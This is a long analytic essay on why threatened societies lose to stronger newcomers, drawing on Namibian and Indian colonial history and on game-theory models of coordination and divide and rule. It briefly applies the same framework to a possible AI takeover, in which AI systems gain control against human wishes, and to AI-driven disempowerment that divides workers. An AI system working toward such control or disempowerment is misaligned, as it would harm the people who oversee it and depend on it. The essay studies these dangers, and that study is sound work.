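# Recognizing a Threat Without the Means to Act on It

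## Telling apart failures of perception, coordination and capacity

Hendrik Witbooi, who led the Witbooi Nama in what is now Namibia, understood the danger from the Germans but still lost to them. In August 1892 he wrote to the British magistrate at Walvis Bay that the German was a powerful man "who wants to invade our country". Two years later German troops encircled his camp, his supplies ran low, and he surrendered, as Blackler recounts in *From Boondoggle to Settlement Colony* (2017).

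A society can lose its independence to a stronger newcomer in three ways. In a failure of perception, those who could have acted did not see the danger in time. In a failure of coordination, enough of them saw it and together they could have resisted, but they did not act together. In a failure of capacity, they lacked the people, money, weapons or time to succeed even if they had acted together.

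All three definitions depend on what counts as recognizing a threat. From here on, recognition means a correct belief, held by people able to make decisions for a society, that a rival or newcomer threatens its independence. A trader or junior officer's knowledge of the threat does not count as recognition until a ruler or council believes it too. One ruler may also recognize a threat that his neighbour does not, so any claim that "they saw it coming" has to specify who did.

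The same distinctions apply to dangers that have not yet arrived, such as a possible AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. An accurate early warning would help only to the extent that companies and governments could agree on a response and had the physical means to carry it out.

### Asking what would have changed the outcome

A thought experiment separates the three failures by changing one condition at a time and asking whether the threatened side would still have lost. If it would have survived had all its decision-makers known the truth ten years earlier, the defeat was a failure of perception. If it would have survived had its rival chiefs or princes acted together, knowing only what they knew at the time, the failure was one of coordination. If it would have survived with more arms and money, but with the same knowledge and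 divisions, the failure was one of capacity.

If either knowledge or unity alone would have saved a society, the lack of either explains its defeat equally well. If no single addition would have saved it because it lacked two things at once, we have to consider what it lacked in pairs. Strictly, a defeat shows a failure of capacity only if the society would still have lost with both knowledge and unity.

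Witbooi's defeat is a fair test of the method. In April 1893 soldiers under Curt von François, the German commander, attacked his settlement at Hoornkrans and killed nearly a hundred women and children, but Witbooi escaped with most of his fighting men. Voigts, a German merchant then trading at the Herero centre of Okahandja, writes in his memoir, *Introduction. Hendrik Witbooi*, that one of Witbooi's lieutenants then came by night to ask Samuel Maharero, the paramount chief of the neighbouring Herero, to join a revolt, and that Samuel refused. Voigts adds that Witbooi, who was short of ammunition, then went in person to Walvis Bay to look for some on British territory. Witbooi therefore lacked both allies and arms at the same time.

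In the 1880s, an alliance between the Herero and the Nama would quite possibly have been enough to resist Germany for a while. Blackler notes that no German colonial troops arrived until 1889, and in August of that year François was asking Berlin to bring his force up to fifty men, with one cannon. The Herero and the Nama together could surely have driven out a garrison of that size. But Germany could send more troops, and by March 1893 a column of 214 soldiers was marching inland from Walvis Bay. It is hard to say whether Berlin would have sent those men against a united country or given up the colony. Withdrawal was at least conceivable, since an editorial in the leading German colonial newspaper had argued in 1887 that the empire must either defend its prestige there or abandon the territory. By 1894, unity alone was probably no longer enough.

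It is hard to hold everything else fixed here, because the attacker also reacts. Blackler's main argument is that Witbooi's refusal to submit pushed German officials to enlarge a cheap commercial venture into a settlement colony with a bigger garrison. If that is right, an earlier and wider resistance might have frightened Berlin off or brought the soldiers sooner, and the thought experiment cannot settle which.

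### Whose perception, and on what evidence

When one leader sees a threat that his neighbours do not, their failure to perceive it can easily be mistaken for disunity. The Herero chief Maharero, Samuel's father, signed a protection treaty with Germany in October 1885. On its face, signing it suggests that he had missed the danger Witbooi later described.

The surviving letters make that reading doubtful. In *Kama Herero to Frederick Chesson, Aug 20 1885*, which carries Maharero's mark and was sent to a campaigner for indigenous peoples in London, the chief asked for deliverance from "these Germans who seize our country without our wish". He had therefore recognised the threat at least two months before he signed the treaty. Blackler argues that Maharero signed because he wanted help defending his cattle against raids by Witbooi's Nama, and that he turned against the Germans when they proved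 too weak to provide it.

*Robert Lewis to Frederick Chesson, 8 January 1886* gives another account of the signing, in which German envoys arrived at the chief's house after sunset with brandy and got three drunken men to sign during the night. This may be true, but Lewis was working for the Herero and had strong reason to want the treaty void. He also seems to have been away on their business at the time, so his account is not enough to base a case on.

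If Maharero's reasons were the ones Blackler gives, the Herero failure was mostly one of coordination. Both leaders came to see the German danger, but each also saw a threat in the other, who was closer and had already done harm. Samuel Maharero's answer in 1893 fits this. When Voigts asked him about it the next day, Samuel said that turning against the Germans would be "absolute folly", since the Witboois were possessed of the devil. Voigts was hostile to Witbooi and his trade depended on German order, so his picture of Herero gratitude to the Germans is probably exaggerated. Samuel's refusal is easier to believe, because it followed nearly a decade of raids.

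Witbooi also recognized the threat later than his reputation suggests. In March 1889 he was still asking the German commissioner to stay neutral while he fought a rival captain, and his plain statement about invasion came in 1892. If he had known in 1882 what he knew ten years later, he might never have raided the Herero, and Maharero would then have had less need of a protector. The perception and unity runs of the test overlap here, because earlier recognition might also have reduced the conflict between the two groups.

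Even a clear statement of danger is not always evidence of belief. Witbooi's letter of August 1892 went to an official of the one power that might restrain Germany, and Blackler reads it as a bid for British support. Maharero's letter was a plea to Britain as well. People who want a protector have a motive to paint the other power black. Conduct is better evidence than words, especially where it costs something. When François offered Witbooi 5,000 marks a year to stop attacking other African communities, Witbooi did not take it, and he told François that a chief under another's protection is no longer independent. (Giving up the raids would have cost him something as well, so even this is not clean proof.)

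Hindsight is the other hazard, because a chronicler who knows the outcome can easily credit a dead man with foresight he never expressed. The evidence for Witbooi's foresight is unusually good. Hillebrecht, in *Hendrik Witbooi and Samuel Maharero*, explains that his "diary" is a book of copied letters, which German forces captured at Hoornkrans in 1893, so nobody could have improved its contents after the defeat. Hillebrecht also warns against turning either man into a flawless hero, since the two fought each other and fought side by side, both for the Germans and against them. Witbooi died of a German bullet in 1905, but by Voigts's account he had brought more than a hundred men to help the German governor put down a Herero rising in 1896, four years after warning about the Germans.

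A ruler can also judge the enemy correctly but misjudge his own side. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* argues that strategic surprises in recent wars came partly from flawed self-perception, as well as from mistakes about the adversary. A king who knows an invasion is coming but overrates his own army has recognised the threat in the sense defined above, and will still prepare for it badly.

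### What foresight is worth, in numbers

A small calculation shows why the order of the steps matters. Suppose that a threatened society must see the danger, combine, and have enough strength, and that the chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The second figure is the chance of combining once the danger is seen, and the third is the chance of having enough strength once both have happened. The chance of success is the product:

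0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%.

Now make foresight perfect and change nothing else:

1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

Perfect foresight would double the chance of success from 3% to 6%, so defeat would still be almost certain. With foresight at 0.5, perfect coordination would raise the chance to 15%, and certain strength would raise it to 10%. The largest gain comes from fixing the weakest step, which in this example is coordination.

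The figures are invented, and nobody has measured such chances for any of the societies in the table below. The model also leaves out luck, since an attacker may lose interest or need its troops for a war elsewhere. A single kingdom may not need partners at all.

A deeper fault is that the calculation treats the steps as independent. Seeing a threat early gives a society time to make treaties and acquire rifles. Suppose that knowing ten years ahead raises the chance of combining to 0.4 and the chance of having enough strength to 0.5. The chance of success then rises to 1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Of the 17 percentage points gained over the original 3%, three come from seeing the threat and 14 from what people did with the extra years. Foresight can therefore be valuable, but mostly through how people use the time it gives them. Whether rulers who saw threats early used that time well enough is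 a question for the historical record.

### The gap between warning and response

Intelligence scholars encountered a similar problem when they asked why governments with large warning services are still taken by surprise. Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that major failures stem mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and much less from analysts missing the relevant data. In a passage quoted by Kitchens in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that collectors of raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes, professional analysts occasionally do, and the decision-makers who read their work do so most often. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, applied the argument to the surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Stalin had abundant warning of its designs,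 but he believed he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

The notes to *Analysis, War, and Decision* describe how someone who gives a sensible warning can lose credibility with his colleagues. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong, and when he was right in October, he could no longer persuade his colleagues. The same notes cite the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction looks false. Some of the best warnings are therefore recorded as mistakes, which makes warning seem to fail more often than it does.

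Most of this still counts as failure of perception, because the people able to decide did not believe the warning. Other cases are harder to classify. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who found that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials did not take up these warnings because they were pursuing other, sometimes contradictory, policies. A president committed to another policy may half believe a warning and find it inconvenient.

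*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading warnings on three scales instead of sorting them into successes and failures. The scales measure how accurate and timely the analysis was, how well the message travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision-makers were. Ikani used 23 public records to grade British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance within a single case often differed sharply between scales. This grading is useful to a historian of conquest because recognition of a threat also comes in degrees. But even a warning with full marks on all three scales only brings a government to the point of responding, and its allies may still refuse to join or its army may still be too small.

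Work on preventing wars took up the step from warning to response. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, started from the one point on which specialists agreed, that preventive action has no chance without early warning. But warning alone is not enough, and the gap between knowing of a coming crisis and doing something effective about it is now usually called the "warning-response gap". Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a recent example. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* credits American intelligence with correctly assessing the likely invasion and its timing and warning of it publicly, but judges that the policy response matched neither the clarity nor the urgency of the warning.

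The phrase "warning-response gap" is too broad. It can mean that leaders did not believe the warning, that they believed it but could not agree on a response, or that they agreed but had no adequate way to respond. These failures need different remedies, and better intelligence directly helps only with the first. The cases in the table are useful because in most of them at least one leader clearly believed the warning.

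| Place and leaders | Dates | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia: Hendrik Witbooi | 1884–1894 | German colonial rule | Surrendered in September 1894 |
| India: Mysore, the Marathas, Hyderabad | 1770s–1818 | East India Company | Mysore and the Marathas defeated; Hyderabad kept its throne but not its foreign policy |
| Great Lakes and Ohio country: Neolin, Pontiac | 1763–1766 | British garrisons and settlers | Took most of the smaller forts, failed at Detroit and Fort Pitt, made peace |
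| Ohio Valley and beyond: Tecumseh, Tenskwatawa | 1805–1813 | United States expansion | Tecumseh died in battle; the confederacy broke up |
| Mysore: Tipu Sultan's search for foreign allies | 1780s–1799 | East India Company | Lost about half his territory in 1792, and his life and throne in 1799 |
| Lesotho: Moshoeshoe I | 1858–1868 | Orange Free State | British annexation; his people kept a reduced territory |
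| Ethiopia: Menelik II | 1889–1896 | Italy | Won at Adwa and stayed independent |
| Siam: Mongkut, Chulalongkorn | 1855–1909 | Britain and France | Stayed independent, ceded outlying territories |

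## Getting rivals to combine: collective action and divide and rule

Years of raids helped keep Samuel Maharero from joining Hendrik Witbooi. Parties under the same threat may also fail to unite for other reasons, some of which apply even to neighbours on good terms.

Suppose ten chiefs face an invader, and each can send a hundred men at a cost equivalent to 50 cattle. Each contingent raises the chance of victory by three percentage points, and victory is worth 1,000 cattle to every chief, whether or not he sent anyone. A chief who sends his men gains 30 cattle on average but loses 50, so he does better keeping them home. If all ten send men, the chance of victory rises by 30 points, and each chief gains 300 cattle on average at a cost of 50. This is a collective-action problem: all would gain from joint effort, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others, which is called free riding.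 A better warning would not change these incentives, since all ten chiefs may already see the danger clearly.

An ally may also be a danger. After a victory, the strongest member of an alliance still has an army in the field and could turn it on his partners. He can promise beforehand not to, but they have no way to hold him to it. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the others cannot trust one side to keep it once circumstances or relative strength change.

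Rivals sometimes combine despite that fear. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) modelled three power-holders who share the spoils of office according to their strength. Any two can combine to remove the third, and they may do so even when both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia did much the same. They combined against the Ottoman Empire in 1912 and took almost all its Balkan territory, and in June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over how to divide it.

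Danger also reaches some people sooner than others. A chief on the coast may lose land this year, while one far inland may have twenty years before settlers arrive and little desire to fight now. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes the same pattern among workers whom AI may replace. In 2022, many illustrators thought image generators were overhyped, so they waited. When illustrators began losing income a year later, people in professions that AI had not yet reached gave them little help.

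A stronger side can exploit this by dealing with each party separately. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, Spier and Che (2008) model a lawsuit with one defendant, several plaintiffs and fixed costs of going to trial. The defendant makes each plaintiff a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and they settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. Plaintiffs do worse when there are more of them, and worse still when the defendant makes the offers one after another. A chief who expects his neighbours to make terms with the enemy is in a similar position, because he would have to fight alone.

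### What unity is worth

Park and Tegmark built a model that puts a number on what a threatened side loses by being divided. They picture a war as a row of battlefields. The threatened side has total strength F, in m equal parts, and its opponent has total strength sF, in n equal parts. One part from each side fights at a time, and each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the size of its part. The odds against the threatened side in each battle are therefore r to 1, where

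r = sm/n.

Its chance of winning any one battle is 1/(1 + r). After each battle the front moves one place towards the loser. The threatened side wins the war if it gets n places ahead of where it started, and loses if it falls m places behind. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers with m and n coins bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left. The threatened side's chance of winning the war is

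q = (1 − r^m) / (1 − r^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when r = 1.

Take an undivided opponent (n = 1) with twice the total strength (s = 2).

| Parts on the threatened side (m) | Odds against it in each battle (r) | Chance of winning a battle | Chance of winning the war (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 6 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With two parts, the threatened side wins the first battle and the war one time in five. If it loses, its other part has to win a battle just to return the front to its starting point. That second chance raises q from 0.20 to 0.24, which does not make up for having only half the strength in each battle.

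Uniting three parties doubles their chance of winning, from 0.17 to 0.33. They would still lose two wars out of three, because the opponent is twice as strong as all of them together. The remaining problem is a lack of capacity, which no treaty among the three can fix.

### When joining pays

Whether a ruler gains by joining is a further calculation. Park and Tegmark suppose that joining costs each member c at once, and that victory brings him a benefit b in every later period. He cares less about a benefit the later it comes, at a discount rate d, so the whole stream is worth b/(e^d − 1) to him today. If his joining would reduce the number of parts from m₀ to m₁, he joins when

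[q(m₁) − q(m₀)] × b/(e^d − 1) > c.

In words, the gain in the chance of victory, times the discounted benefit of victory, must exceed the cost of joining.

Short-sightedness easily breaks this condition. Suppose two kingdoms face the opponent in the table, so that uniting raises q by 0.095, and let b be one year's revenue. A king with a discount rate of 5% a year values victory at 19.5 years' revenue and will pay up to 1.86 years' revenue for the alliance. A king who recognises the threat equally well but has a discount rate of 50%, perhaps because he is old or doubts his throne will last, will pay at most 0.15 years' revenue, or about eight weeks' worth.

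Defeatism affects the patient king's decision through q. If he believes that the enemy is twenty times as strong as the two kingdoms together, when it is only twice as strong, he thinks that uniting would raise the chance of victory by only 2.3 percentage points. He will then pay no more than 0.44 years' revenue, a quarter of what he should. A complacent king makes the opposite mistake but also pays too little, because he thinks the two kingdoms will win whether or not they unite.

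Hoping for favour from the winner lowers b, the difference between a ruler's life after victory and his life under the winner. If he expects the winner to leave him most of his revenue, b is small. If he also expects to receive his neighbour's land, b is negative, and he would refuse to join even if joining required no sacrifice. Park and Tegmark call the second attitude collaborationist and suggest that such people may misjudge their own interests. Some do, but a ruler who backs the stronger side is sometimes right about what he will get.

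### How far to trust the model

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best only when the opponent is strong enough. Against an undivided opponent, one part does better than two only if the opponent's strength, s, is above 0.5. At s = 0.3, the chance of winning is 0.77 for one part, 0.82 for two and 0.79 for three. The main danger to the stronger side is one unlucky battle, and a second army gives it another chance.

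The answer also depends on how much chance decides each battle, which Park and Tegmark vary in an extended version. When the larger force always wins, an undivided opponent with s = 0.8 loses to a united side but beats the same side split in two, while an opponent with s = 2 wins either way. In that case, unity decides the war only if the threatened parties are together stronger than the opponent but separately weaker, which is what the term "failure of coordination" describes.

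Several of the model's simplifications matter more for rulers than for armies. Battles come one at a time, which leaves out the case of two kings who attack on the same day without a treaty and force the enemy to split his troops. All members are equal in the model, but real alliances have large and small members, and an invader can pick off the small ones or bribe the large one. Any member can veto the alliance, and nobody can stay out while the others fight. This removes free riding, because each of the ten chiefs would send his men if he knew that his refusal would keep the other nine at home.

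Fear of a dominant ally is also missing, because b is the same whether the parties win together or apart, but it is easy to add. The two kingdoms have a 0.24 chance of victory if they fight separately and a 0.33 chance if they fight together. If a king expects a dominant partner to take more than about 29% of what victory is worth to him, he does better alone, even if joining is free.

As evidence, Park and Tegmark describe three campaigns. In 1796–97 Napoleon, with 38,000 men, separated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops and beat them in turn. The Ottomans split up their field armies in the First Balkan War and lost them one after another. In North Africa in 1940–41, a British force of 36,000 routed 150,000 Italians whose camps were too far apart to help each other. These campaigns are evidence of how divided forces fare in battle, but they reveal little about how rivals decide whether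 to combine. In two of them a single state spread out its own army, so no one had to decide whether to join an alliance. Three selected examples also cannot show how often the divided side loses.

### How a stronger side keeps rivals apart

The opponent in this model fights but never makes anyone an offer. Divide and rule means using separate deals, threats or favours to keep opponents apart and face each one alone. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that the maxim covers several mechanisms, which they sort using two standard games. In a stag hunt, everyone does best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who turns up alone gets nothing, so anyone who doubts the others hunts a hare instead. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each player would gain by cheating in any single round and holds back only to preserve later cooperation. Posner and colleagues then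 add an outsider whom cooperation would harm, and who can sabotage the players' communications, bribe them or penalise them.

Rivals in a stag hunt want to cooperate and need only reassurance that the others will too. A trusted messenger may be enough to unite them, and an enemy may be able to stop them by intercepting him. In a prisoners' dilemma, rivals can understand each other perfectly and still cheat, so they need some way to ensure that cheating leaves the cheater worse off.

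Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, model the divider as a ruler who plunders his own subjects. The subjects could depose him if they cooperated. He prevents this by threatening to tax heavily anyone who suggests it and to share the proceeds with those whose support he needs. If the subjects believe the threat, nobody proposes deposing him, he never has to pay the bribe, and the country may look contented.

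Posner and colleagues' catalogue is more useful for studying conquest, because an invader also starts as an outsider. Acemoglu and colleagues better explain why dividing people can be so cheap, but their ruler already controls the taxes and faces weak institutions. An invader has to fund his first bribes himself or promise land he has not yet taken. Anyone who accepts such a promise also faces a commitment problem, since the invader will need him less once his neighbours have fallen.

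Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested a threat of this kind on students at two universities. Each group had a leader and two responders. If the leader robbed one responder, the victim lost 6 units and the leader gained 3, of which he could give 1 to the other responder as a bribe. The robbery failed only if both responders paid to resist it. A purely selfish responder never resists when only the other is robbed, and the victim, expecting this, doesn't resist either. The leaders soon learned to rob one responder at a time. In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69% of their attempts to rob both. After that, more than 95% of their robberies targeted only one.

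Leaders in the later rounds used divide and rule 92.5% of the time when the players were strangers who changed groups every round and could not communicate. The rate fell to 75.3% when the responders could privately signal whether they meant to resist, and below 45% when they could signal and also stayed in the same group for all 50 rounds. The signal that mattered most came from the responder whom the leader favoured. The two responders resisted together 48 to 70% of the time when both had signalled that they would, but at most 4% of the time when the favoured one had not.

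Barry Weingast, the political scientist whose game Cason and Mui adapted, argued that repeated dealings help people combine against a predatory leader. They do, but they also give the leader time to take revenge. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader mostly got his way, only the favourite resisted in the opening round, and in eight of those nine he made her his next victim. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. The effect of revenge is probably larger outside the laboratory, because these players risked a few dollars, while a favoured chief risks his land and perhaps his life.

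A conqueror may not need to create the quarrels he uses. Kenkel (2023), in *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*, asked whether a ruler who lives off a country gains from its internal divisions. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, summarised an earlier version of the model, in which groups divide their effort between producing goods, resisting the conqueror and fighting each other. Groups that fight each other resist less, but they also produce less. The conqueror gets a larger share of a smaller total, so he would usually be better off with a united population. The exception is a country that lives on natural resources, where fighting destroys little of what he wants to take. If a country is already divided, however, he gains by exploiting the divisions.

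Wang and Alder (2021), in *Divide and Rule*, reach a different result by looking at what people learn. In their model, an elite starts a conflict so that two groups stop dealing with each other and never learn how much they would gain by continuing. The resulting distrust can outlast the conflict. Neither model shows which practice was more common. Kenkel's model fits Namibia better, since Witbooi was already raiding Herero cattle when Maharero signed his treaty with Germany.

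### The tools of division and the answers to them

| The stronger side's tool | Why it works | Counter | Weakness of the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate peace | The first to leave gets the best terms | Hostages; shared command | A desperate ruler may sacrifice a hostage |
| Bribes of money, land or office | The payment is certain and victory is not | Pooled land that no member may sell alone | The buyer may enforce the sale anyway |
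| Backing one claimant to a throne | The claimant owes his position to the outsider | Marriages between ruling families; agreement on one heir | Marriages produce new claimants |
| Punishing the first to resist | Everyone waits for someone else to begin | Automatic penalties for failing to help | Members may misuse the penalties |

In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) discusses how states can cooperate when no authority stands above them. They can change what each side gains or loses, lengthen the time over which they expect to deal with each other, and get better at telling who has defected. Hostages change what a ruler stands to lose, because one who makes a separate peace may lose a son. Marriages lengthen the expected relationship by giving each family grandchildren at the other's court. Shared command makes defection easier to detect, since a general in a joint camp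 will notice when his partner's regiments prepare to leave.

A promise alone does none of these things. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace, but Russia's new Bolshevik government made one in March 1918.

If chiefs pool their land so that none has the right to sell any of it without the others' consent, an invader gains little by bribing one of them, provided that the chiefs can keep the invader off the land.

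Automatic penalties are the most direct remedy for free riding. A chief will send his men if he knows that staying at home will lose him grazing rights worth more than the 50 cattle he saves. But the members have to agree on who broke the rules. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo modelled an employer who deals with a series of workers, each of whom can warn the next that the employer cheated. A worker can then shirk and demand pay anyway by threatening to make a false report, and such threats can destroy cooperation completely. A member of an alliance could likewise extort money from an honest partner by threatening to accuse him of secret talks with the enemy. Barron and Guo found that investigating the workers' own effort can restore some cooperation. Allies would need an investigator they all trusted, and rulers who were recently at war with each other would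 find it hard to agree on one.

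## Why Indian powers did not combine against the East India Company

Early in 1780, the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore agreed to attack the East India Company together, after years of fighting one another. The Company was a British trading corporation that had held the right to collect Bengal's taxes since 1765. The Marathas were a confederacy of ruling families under a hereditary chief minister, the Peshwa, at Poona. The Peshwa was then a small boy, and his minister Nana Phadnavis governed for him. Nizam Ali, known as the Nizam, ruled Hyderabad, and a general named Haidar Ali had ruled Mysore since 1761.

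Haidar kept his part of the bargain by invading the country around Madras in July 1780, and he destroyed a Company column at Pollilur in September. His partners were easier to detach from the alliance. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor-general, gave the district of Guntur back to the Nizam's brother, and the Nizam stayed out of the war. Hastings also paid the Maratha ruler of Nagpur, whose army had marched to the edge of Bengal, not to invade it.

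The most useful defector was Mahadji Shinde, a powerful Maratha chief, who negotiated the Treaty of Salbai on the Peshwa's behalf in May 1782. According to *A History of the Mahrattas* (Grant Duff, 1826), the treaty left Shinde virtually independent of Poona, and Hastings let him know that the Company would not interfere with his plans at Delhi, where the death of the Mughal emperor's chief minister had just left an opening. Shinde valued this opportunity more than the gold Haidar was offering for an invasion of Bengal.

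Nana put off ratifying the treaty for seven months while he bargained with both sides. He told the British that he was Haidar's firm ally, and told Haidar's envoys that the Marathas would join the British unless Haidar gave back the Maratha lands south of the Krishna. Haidar died on 7 December 1782, and the Peshwa's government ratified the treaty 13 days later. Haidar's son Tipu fought on until March 1784, when he made a separate peace. That June, Nana and the Nizam met to plan a joint attack on him.

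The league failed even though its members had recognized the danger from the Company and joined together to fight it. Each of them also wanted something that another member held, or that he could get sooner from Hastings than by winning the war.

### Joining the Company against Mysore

In the Third Mysore War of 1790–92, the Marathas and the Nizam fought on the Company's side. According to Grant Duff, Nana had made the first approach at the end of 1787, offering Lord Cornwallis, the new governor-general, a defensive alliance against Tipu. Cornwallis thought the offer very important but declined it because an Act of Parliament forbade him to accept until Tipu had committed an open act of hostility. Tipu did so in December 1789, when he attacked Travancore, a kingdom allied to the Company.

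Under their 1790 treaties with the Company, the Marathas and the Nizam were each to send 25,000 men, and the three allies would divide their conquests equally. The Company needed the help. In 1791 Cornwallis reached Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, but had to abandon his plan to besiege it, and his army was in distress until the Marathas unexpectedly arrived. The next year the allies forced Tipu to give up about half his territory.

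Historians long explained the allies' choice as short-sightedness. Hasan (1971), in *History of Tipu Sultan*, judged that the Marathas never seriously realised that Tipu was their only protection against the British. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, examined the negotiations before the war and concluded instead that the allies acted strategically in their own interest when they relied on the Company's promises. Those promises had become more credible because Pitt's India Act of 1784 had limited the Company's scope for unprovoked attacks and changed how it behaved.

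The Nizam's bargaining, which Hasan follows through the Company's records, fits this argument. The Nizam's main fear was that the Marathas, his allies in the coming war, would overrun Hyderabad while his army was away fighting Tipu. Three years earlier, when he and the Marathas were allies in another war against Mysore, the Maratha chief Tukoji Holkar had raided the Nizam's territory in collusion with Tipu. The Nizam therefore asked for a treaty article guaranteeing his kingdom. Cornwallis refused to put a guarantee in writing because it would have insulted the Marathas, but he promised privately that if they attacked during the war, the Company would be "bound by the strictest ties of honour to employ their whole force". The Nizam eventually accepted this promise.

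Tipu's offers did not win him comparable trust. When the Nizam sent envoys to him in 1787 and 1788, Tipu offered to restore the lands that Hyderabad had held under its founder and proposed a marriage between his son and the Nizam's daughter. The Nizam rejected the marriage as beneath him, according to Grant Duff, and the talks failed. At Poona, Tipu's agents offered money and territory for Maratha help, or at least neutrality. Nana had already decided to join the British, but he kept the agents hoping until he had extracted 15 lakh rupees from them (1.5 million, or roughly £150,000), then sent them home.

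Even so, the Act explains less than it seems to. Indian rulers were already making separate deals with the Company before any such law restrained it, since the league of 1780 fell apart two years before Parliament passed the Act. A third of the conquests was also an attractive offer even to a ruler who trusted nobody. The Marathas and the Nizam had old losses to Mysore to recover, and had attacked it without British troops in the mid-1780s. The Company's credibility is needed mainly to explain why they were willing to let it grow stronger too.

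Cornwallis had also found a way around the Act. In 1789 he wrote the Nizam a letter that he declared as binding as a treaty. It promised the Nizam Company battalions on condition that he never used them against Britain's allies, and the list of allies omitted Tipu. Grant Duff, himself a British officer, thought this "more objectionable than an avowed defensive alliance". An account of the Travancore dispute on Scroll.in goes further and argues that the fighting there gave Cornwallis the excuse for war he had been looking for. The Nizam had received the letter himself, so he had reason to know that the Act could be evaded.

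Oak and Swamy (2009), in *Commitment and Conquest*, called commitment "the key to conquest". In the 2010 version of the paper, they made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. They accepted that military strength and mutual distrust among Indian rulers were correct explanations, and added that the Company's credibility, though imperfect, was essential.

### What the promises were worth

The Company shared the conquests of 1792 with both its allies, the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad. In 1795 the Marathas attacked the Nizam over unpaid tribute and beat him at Kharda. Sir John Shore, who had succeeded Cornwallis, kept the Company out of the war. Cornwallis had promised protection only for the length of the war against Tipu, so Shore broke no pledge. But the law that kept the Company from attacking its neighbours also made it a poor protector, and the Nizam turned to French officers to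 build up his army.

Richard Wellesley became governor-general in 1798, with Parliament's restriction still in force. Within a few months he had persuaded the Nizam to disband the French-led troops and pay for Company ones instead. In 1799 he invaded Mysore, and Tipu died defending his capital. Hasan writes that Wellesley had decided before the invasion to destroy Tipu's dynasty, and that Henry Dundas, the minister responsible for India, favoured annexing the whole kingdom. The Act relied on ministers in London to restrain the Company, but Dundas wanted to take at least as much as Wellesley did. London replaced Wellesley in 1805, after his wars had become very expensive, but the Company kept most of what he had won.

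Oak and Swamy are probably right about 1790. A ruler who trusted the Company that year got what it had promised him and several years without a British attack, which was more than he could expect from his neighbours. But his trust rested on a law he had no power to enforce. After Mysore fell, fewer Indian powers were left to punish the Company for breaking its word. The allies had helped to create this commitment problem, and it is hard to say whether they overlooked it or cared more about the next few years.

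On hearing of Tipu's death, Nana supposedly said that "Poona will now be the next victim". If he did, he had recognised the danger clearly, but too late to help Mysore. The remark is still quoted, for example in Grey System's blog post *The Loss of His Right Arm*, which takes it from a 1980 book. Hasan had printed it earlier, citing the third volume of Govind Sardesai's *New History of the Marathas*, published in the 1940s. Hasan names no letter or witness from 1799, and the remark cannot be traced further back than Sardesai.

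Nana's conduct is better evidence. Grant Duff, writing within living memory of Nana, reports that Nana respected the English but that, as political enemies, "no one regarded them with more jealousy and alarm." Nana opposed letting English troops into Maratha territory on Wellesley's terms if the government could recover without them. In 1799 Poona also refused Wellesley's offer of a share of Mysore because of the conditions attached.

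### How a ruler paid for the army that held him

Those terms were a subsidiary alliance, a treaty under which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops commanded by British officers and stationed in or near his territory. He could no longer make war or negotiate with other states without the Company's consent, and he usually had to dismiss any French officers he employed. A ruler afraid of his neighbours or his own generals could see this as a good bargain in the first year.

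A ruler who paid the Company to defend him had less revenue left to pay his own army. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy estimates in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) that Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain, paid the Company the equivalent of 74% of its revenue for its defence in the late 1780s and early 1790s. Awadh collected roughly £0.7 million a year, so its ruler had less than £0.2 million left for his court, officials and any soldiers of his own.

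A ruler who fell behind with the payments could hand over land instead. In 1800 the Nizam ceded all the land he had gained from Mysore, and in 1801 Wellesley made the ruler of Awadh surrender about half his territory. These cessions made the loss permanent, although they looked like relief from a debt. A ruler could threaten to stop paying cash, but to recover ceded land he had to defeat the army that its taxes supported.

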